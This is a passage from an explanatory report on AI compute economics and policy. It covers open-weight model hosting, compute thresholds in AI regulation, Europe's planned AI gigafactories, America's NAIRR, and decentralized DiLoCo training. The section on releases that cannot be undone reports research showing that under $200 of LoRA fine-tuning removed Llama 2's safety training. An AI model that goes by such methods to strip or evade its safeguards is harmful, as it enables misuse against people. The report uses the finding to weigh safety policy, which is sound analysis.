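Many cases fall between those extremes. In Patel's example, a newcomer can serve Kimi at a profit with one rented rack of Nvidia's GB300s, some free software and a listing on OpenRouter. "It's not trivial, but it's not rocket science," he says. He puts a year's compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, so a rack that draws 0.14 megawatts costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million a year. The newcomer needs money and some skill, but doesn't need a research lab or Moonshot's permission.

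The profit may not last. Patel adds that such businesses have already helped push rents up. At $7.19 an hour per chip, a 72-chip rack would cost $4.5 million a year to rent, more than twice his upper figure. A host that signed a long contract early can still make money, but a latecomer may pay most of its earnings to the chips' owner. Price competition between hosts benefits customers, but it doesn't reduce what Nvidia or the cloud companies charge for compute.

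Meta says people can download Muse Spark Open from four places. Three belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the fourth, Hugging Face, is independent. None of the companies that host the model can offer it inside Meta's apps, which billions of people use.

### How good open models are, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at around three months, using a different measure. It later found that the best Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, which is probably a better guide to 2026 because most of the strongest open models were Chinese by then. These figures compare only released models, and the labs use better ones internally.

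The gap doesn't seem to bother OpenRouter's customers, at least. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026 and American developers for 33 per cent. It also counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models among the 164 frontier models released in 2025, so the Chinese share of use was well above the share of releases.

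OpenRouter's figures leave out the labs' direct customers and are a poor measure of spending. If American models cost five times as much per token, customers who sent 66 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models and 33 per cent to American ones would spend only 29 per cent of their money on the Chinese models. The figures are good evidence that developers who can switch freely often find an open model good enough, but weak evidence that the labs are losing their most valuable customers.

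If a lab is short of chips, releasing open weights lets other companies run its models on theirs. When Moonshot had to stop taking subscribers in July, other companies could go on serving the Kimi models they had already downloaded, on chips that Moonshot couldn't buy. Moonshot may earn little or nothing from that, which would make its next training run harder to pay for.

American companies have released more open models since DeepSeek's success. OpenAI published two in August 2025 under a permissive licence, the larger with 117 billion parameters, but kept its best models closed. Nvidia releases its Nemotron models with much of their training data and the methods used to make them. Its motive is similar to Meta's in 2024 but more durable, because people who run a free model need chips. Google also gives away its small Gemma models. Apart from Nvidia, these companies mostly release models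 that don't compete with the products they sell.

Zuckerberg also wants to make it easier to catch up. He defends distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", ABC News reports. Meta was behind both labs, so it had more to gain from distilling other companies' models than it had to lose if they distilled its own.

### Do compute thresholds protect incumbents?

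Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. Supporters of open models often object that such rules help the companies that are already ahead. Large labs can help write the rules, and they can more easily pay for testing and paperwork, which are largely fixed costs. If these came to $2 million per model, they would add 10 to 14 per cent to the $14 million to $20 million it costs to rent the compute for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI would hardly notice them.

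The usual reply is that a threshold is designed to exempt small developers. Someone who adapts Llama for a few thousand dollars uses far less than 10^25 FLOP. Patel, who dislikes the regulation that the labs have called for, says it slows the labs more than it slows Chinese open models. If the labs called for regulation to protect themselves, it hasn't worked very well so far.

The objection is more convincing about duties that an open developer can't carry out. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, block some of them or withdraw it, as a closed lab can. This problem came up in 2024 with California's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Meta and other companies argued that the bill would make developers responsible for what strangers did with their weights. Legislators changed it so that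 anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training a model would take over that responsibility. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, partly because smaller models could be dangerous too.

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but Constantin notes that the exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest Llama 3.1 used nearly four times that threshold, while DeepSeek's V3, which did at least as well on many tests, used a third of the threshold. Muse Spark Open would exceed the threshold in pretraining only if Meta used more than about 40 trillion tokens.

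10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 billion) = 40 trillion

A fixed threshold therefore favours developers with efficient methods over those with a lot of compute, and as methods improve, more capable models will fall below it. Lowering the American thresholds from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic has requested, would cover some of these models. It would also cover companies that can afford one $20 million run but not a large compliance department, which would strengthen the complaint about incumbents.

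### Releases that nobody can undo

The main safety objection is that a developer can't recall the weights after releasing them, even if it discovers a dangerous ability. Safeguards don't help much, because cheap adaptation can also remove them. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed in 2023 that less than $200 of LoRA training on a single chip could make Llama 2 comply with nearly all harmful requests.

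Defenders of open release answer that an open model should be judged by the risk it adds to what people can already do with a search engine or a closed model whose safeguards they have learned to evade. Open models also help the people who defend computer systems and study AI's failures. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it for the most severe risks, and that the model met the company's own standards for release. The extra training is less reassuring than the testing, because Lermen and his colleagues were able to remove Llama 2's safety training. Tests of what the model can do without its safeguards would be more useful.

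The argument about additional risk is sound for the models that people have studied, but it has to be made again for each more capable one. If open models reach a dangerous ability several months after closed ones, governments and companies have that time to prepare, provided the labs tell them about it. This protection weakens as open models catch up.

Zuckerberg replies that concentrated control is itself a danger, and that many people with good AI can keep each other in check. These checks work where defence is at least as easy as attack. Software companies, for example, can find and fix their own mistakes with the same models hackers use. But people would still need vaccines against a new disease, even if they had a better model.

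The cost of serving a model also limits large-scale misuse. A criminal who wants to run thousands of agents needs racks of chips, and a cloud company may notice. The cost is much less of an obstacle to someone who wants help with a single weapon, because one copy of the model is enough and fits on two desktop computers.

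## Public and pooled computing as an alternative

Governments can pay for computing and share it with people who could never raise a frontier lab's capital. People with chips in different places can also pool them to train a model. The European Union is planning large-scale public computing, and several start-ups have trained models on pooled chips.

### Europe's seven gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, invited companies to bid to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these minimum sizes and EU contributions for each site:

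| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| First stage | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Full size | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Power of computing equipment at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the first stage | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Under the EU's plan for AI gigafactories, the EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, or about $34 billion altogether, DW reports. The only firm commitments are €1 billion from the EU for the first stage and at least as much from national governments. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the other €4 billion of EU money depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have yet to agree on. Agence Europe's *European Commission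 launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 of the 27 member states have signed up to buy computing time.

A group of companies finances the site, and no public money pays for construction directly. Once the site is running, the EU and national governments buy computing time there for five years. The operator gets a guaranteed customer, which should help it borrow, and the public doesn't pay if the site never opens. OpenAI's promises to Oracle work in much the same way.

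The EU's purchases also can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, so a large site would have to spend almost €6 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, 150 megawatts of equipment would cost about €4 billion, which would limit the EU's contribution to about €670 million.

### What €30 billion buys

€30 billion pays for about 0.8 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, or about 0.7 at Huang's older figure of $50 billion. The seven sites together need 0.93 gigawatts if each meets the minimum power requirement, though bidders can argue for less. At their 2026 rate of capital expenditure, the largest cloud companies together spend €30 billion every 13 days.

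At their minimum full size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100e, a little over half as much as Colossus 2 in Memphis and about a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But one large site could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 35 days. Europe would have enough computing power to train a very capable model if it had the expertise and the site's other customers could wait. It would have far too little to both match a frontier lab's experiments and serve hundreds of millions of people.

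### Who would use them

The firm public money is €2 billion over five years, or about $456 million a year. At the H100 rents of late 2025 and early 2026, that buys

$456 million ÷ ($1.70 to $2.35 × 8,760 hours) = 22,000 to 31,000 H100e

This is 10 to 14 per cent of the 220,000 H100e that the seven sites must install in the first stage. Germany's JUPITER, Europe's most powerful existing public AI machine, has about 24,000. The firm commitment therefore amounts to roughly one more JUPITER, spread across seven sites. The real amount is probably smaller, because the price also has to cover software tools for developers and ready-made models for public offices and small companies.

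Researchers, public authorities and European companies would share this computing time. A team training a large model would need a big block of chips at once, but the operator only has to provide one on a "best-efforts basis".

The operator can sell the rest of its capacity to customers anywhere in the world, including hyperscalers. These customers can run their own services on rented chips without meeting most of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control, though the operator must still screen their users.

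### What Europe had by December 2026

Europe had not chosen any gigafactory sites by early December 2026. An informal call for ideas drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, but formal bidding has gone slowly. In October, EuroHPC JU moved the bid deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that EuroHPC JU had received no bids, but this is weak evidence of low interest because bidders seldom file three weeks early.

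In a further delay, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027. Private companies were ready to bid, but some of the governments that would be customers had not finished their budgets.

One of the bidding groups consists of Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and Skeleton. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group would spread its chips over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Nscale has also agreed to supply Anthropic. AI labs also want companies that know how to build such sites, and the labs can pay more.

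According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners of the call in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. If contracts are signed in March 2027, the sites could open as late as September 2028. By comparison, xAI had 100,000 H100s in Memphis about five months after it started work on the building.

Until the gigafactories are available, European researchers and small companies can use 19 smaller "AI Factories" in 16 countries, which represent a €2.6 billion investment, according to EuroHPC JU. These already serve independent research.

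### Fifteen per cent by 2030

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, recommended raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that he also wants Europe to set up a chip design company and develop its own models. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes that his plan is not binding. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that an independent group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September.

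Tripling a share in four years means growing 32 per cent faster than the world total every year.

3^(1/4) = 1.32

If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Europe's has to grow 3.3-fold a year until 2030. That rate is between the recent growth rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute, but a whole continent would have to sustain it.

The gigafactories would contribute very little to a 15 per cent share of the world's new capacity. Patel expects the world to add 150 gigawatts from 2026 to 2028, so that share would be 22.5 gigawatts, or 24 times the planned capacity of all seven gigafactories. At $44 billion per gigawatt, 22.5 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion, so private companies would have to build nearly all of it. CFG's *AI preparedness* proposes special zones with faster permits, which would attract investment without much public spending.

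Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a European Commission report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). This is less of an obstacle than the price difference suggests, because electricity is about 7 per cent of an American data centre's yearly cost. Tripling its price would add 14 per cent to that yearly cost.

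The bigger problem is that a target for computing capacity in Europe doesn't determine who controls that capacity. Amazon and Microsoft could build much of it, and they would still decide which customers got the chips.

### Does the money flow back to American companies?

Critics of the gigafactories say much of the money will go to the companies Europe wants to depend on less. Computing hardware makes up about 68 per cent of the cost of a data centre. If the same is true of the gigafactories, their builders will spend about €20 billion of the €30 billion on hardware, twice the public contribution. Most of this would go to American companies at first. The Commission has already signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the chips, according to *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

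Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) adds that the cloud companies may benefit as customers. European data-centre developers already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because these contracts help them recover their investment. A gigafactory that needs large customers quickly is likely to turn to the same companies. Public money would then help build more capacity for firms that already dominate the market.

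Supporters answer that Europe has to begin with the chips that exist. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity". The lead company in each group must be under European control, staff in the EU must run the essential systems, and the operator must switch to European software within four years of opening. The Commission also hopes the sites will eventually use European-designed processors. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 companies, supports the plan but used *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) to press for strong European control.

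The supporters are right that a European operator reduces one kind of dependence. If the US government stopped chip exports or an American cloud company cut off a customer, chips already installed in a European-run site would keep working for a few years, until they needed replacing. The hope that these sites will use European processors is much weaker, since bidders don't have to use any.

The critics have the stronger argument about customers. Operators have to present a plan for attracting more European users over time, but they can start with a few large foreign ones. Marciniak suggests judging public support for private infrastructure partly by whether it leads to anything that companies would not have built anyway, which is called additionality. A site that rents most of its chips to Microsoft would probably fail that test.

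### America's National AI Research Resource

The United States has tried something much smaller. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers free use of government supercomputers and commercial clouds. It began with nearly 4 exaflops of capacity, or roughly 4,000 H100e. More than 150 research teams applied in the first round and 35 got computing time. By 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred projects.

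If 400 projects shared 4,000 H100e equally, each would have ten. That is enough to study or adapt many open-weight models, which is what a lot of academic research needs. A single team using the whole NAIRR pilot would take more than two years to finish a 10^26 FLOP run, but NAIRR was never meant to compete with the labs.

A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years, or about $430 million a year, close to the yearly total of Europe's firm commitments. The pilot instead relied partly on donations, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. Marciniak warns that such credits can steer research towards topics that suit the donor's platform. He thinks universities need enough computing to test companies' claims without depending on those companies.

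### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually split a training run across many chips. Each chip works on different examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the chips average their changes before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange transfers 20 gigabytes of data. This takes 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre, but 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, chips linked over the internet are idle 94 per cent of the time.

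In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *DiLoCo*, a method that makes these exchanges much rarer.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for hundreds of steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites then compare their copies with the starting point and average the changes.
4. They apply the average to the shared model, together with part of the change from earlier rounds, and start again.

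With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in the example compute for 5,000 seconds and communicate for 160, so the chips are busy 97 per cent of the time. In DeepMind's experiments, eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less often produced models as good as those from ordinary training, though the largest model had only 400 million parameters. Copies of a model diverge when they train separately, which tends to make learning less efficient as more sites take part. In later DeepMind experiments, this loss of efficiency was smaller for larger models.

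### The runs so far

Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 across three continents in 2024. The sites exchanged their changes to the model every 100 steps, compressed to one byte per parameter. Prime Intellect reported that the chips were busy 83 per cent of the time. In March 2026 a group called Templar finished training a larger model, Covenant-72B, with participants who could join over the internet without Templar's approval.

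| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Machines | up to 14 servers, 112 H100s | about 20 servers at a time, eight B200s each |
| Result | similar to the smallest LLaMA of 2023 | similar to Llama 2 70B of 2023 |

A 10^26 FLOP run uses about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did, and even DeepSeek's V3 used seven times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B also came out more than two and a half years after the Llama model it matched. Still, the two runs showed that strangers with ordinary internet connections can train a working model from scratch.

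Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because each one can attempt tasks on its own and send back only the results. In 2025, Prime Intellect used outside contributors' machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model and slightly improved its scores in mathematics and programming. Although the company had promoted scattered training, it trained the much stronger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from a Z.ai model.

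Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had been growing about twentyfold a year. If they kept growing that fast while frontier runs grew fourfold a year, they would catch up in a little over three years. By then, a single 100-day run would need more than 3 million H100 equivalents, which would cost well over $10 billion to rent and which volunteers are unlikely to provide.

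### What pooling can and can't replace

Pooling removes the need for a single large site with its own power supply and fast internal network. It doesn't make the chips cheaper, so renting them for a 10^26 FLOP run still costs $140 million to $200 million, wherever they are.

People also can't contribute to DiLoCo training with ordinary home computers. In a standard setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.15 terabytes for Covenant-72B. Each DiLoCo site has to hold the complete model, so every participant needed a data-centre server. Larger models would require a small cluster at each site, so fewer people could take part.

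Pooling is a useful addition to public machines for independent research, especially when the organisers publish the data and methods. It could be worth more for national computing supply, because several European sites could work on the same model without a very fast network between them if their operators agreed to reserve the chips at the same time.

The frontier labs can use these methods too, and have more chips to connect. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, over its own fast network. DiLoCo lets a lab connect its sites over slower links, so it can build data centres wherever electricity is available and still train one model across all of them.
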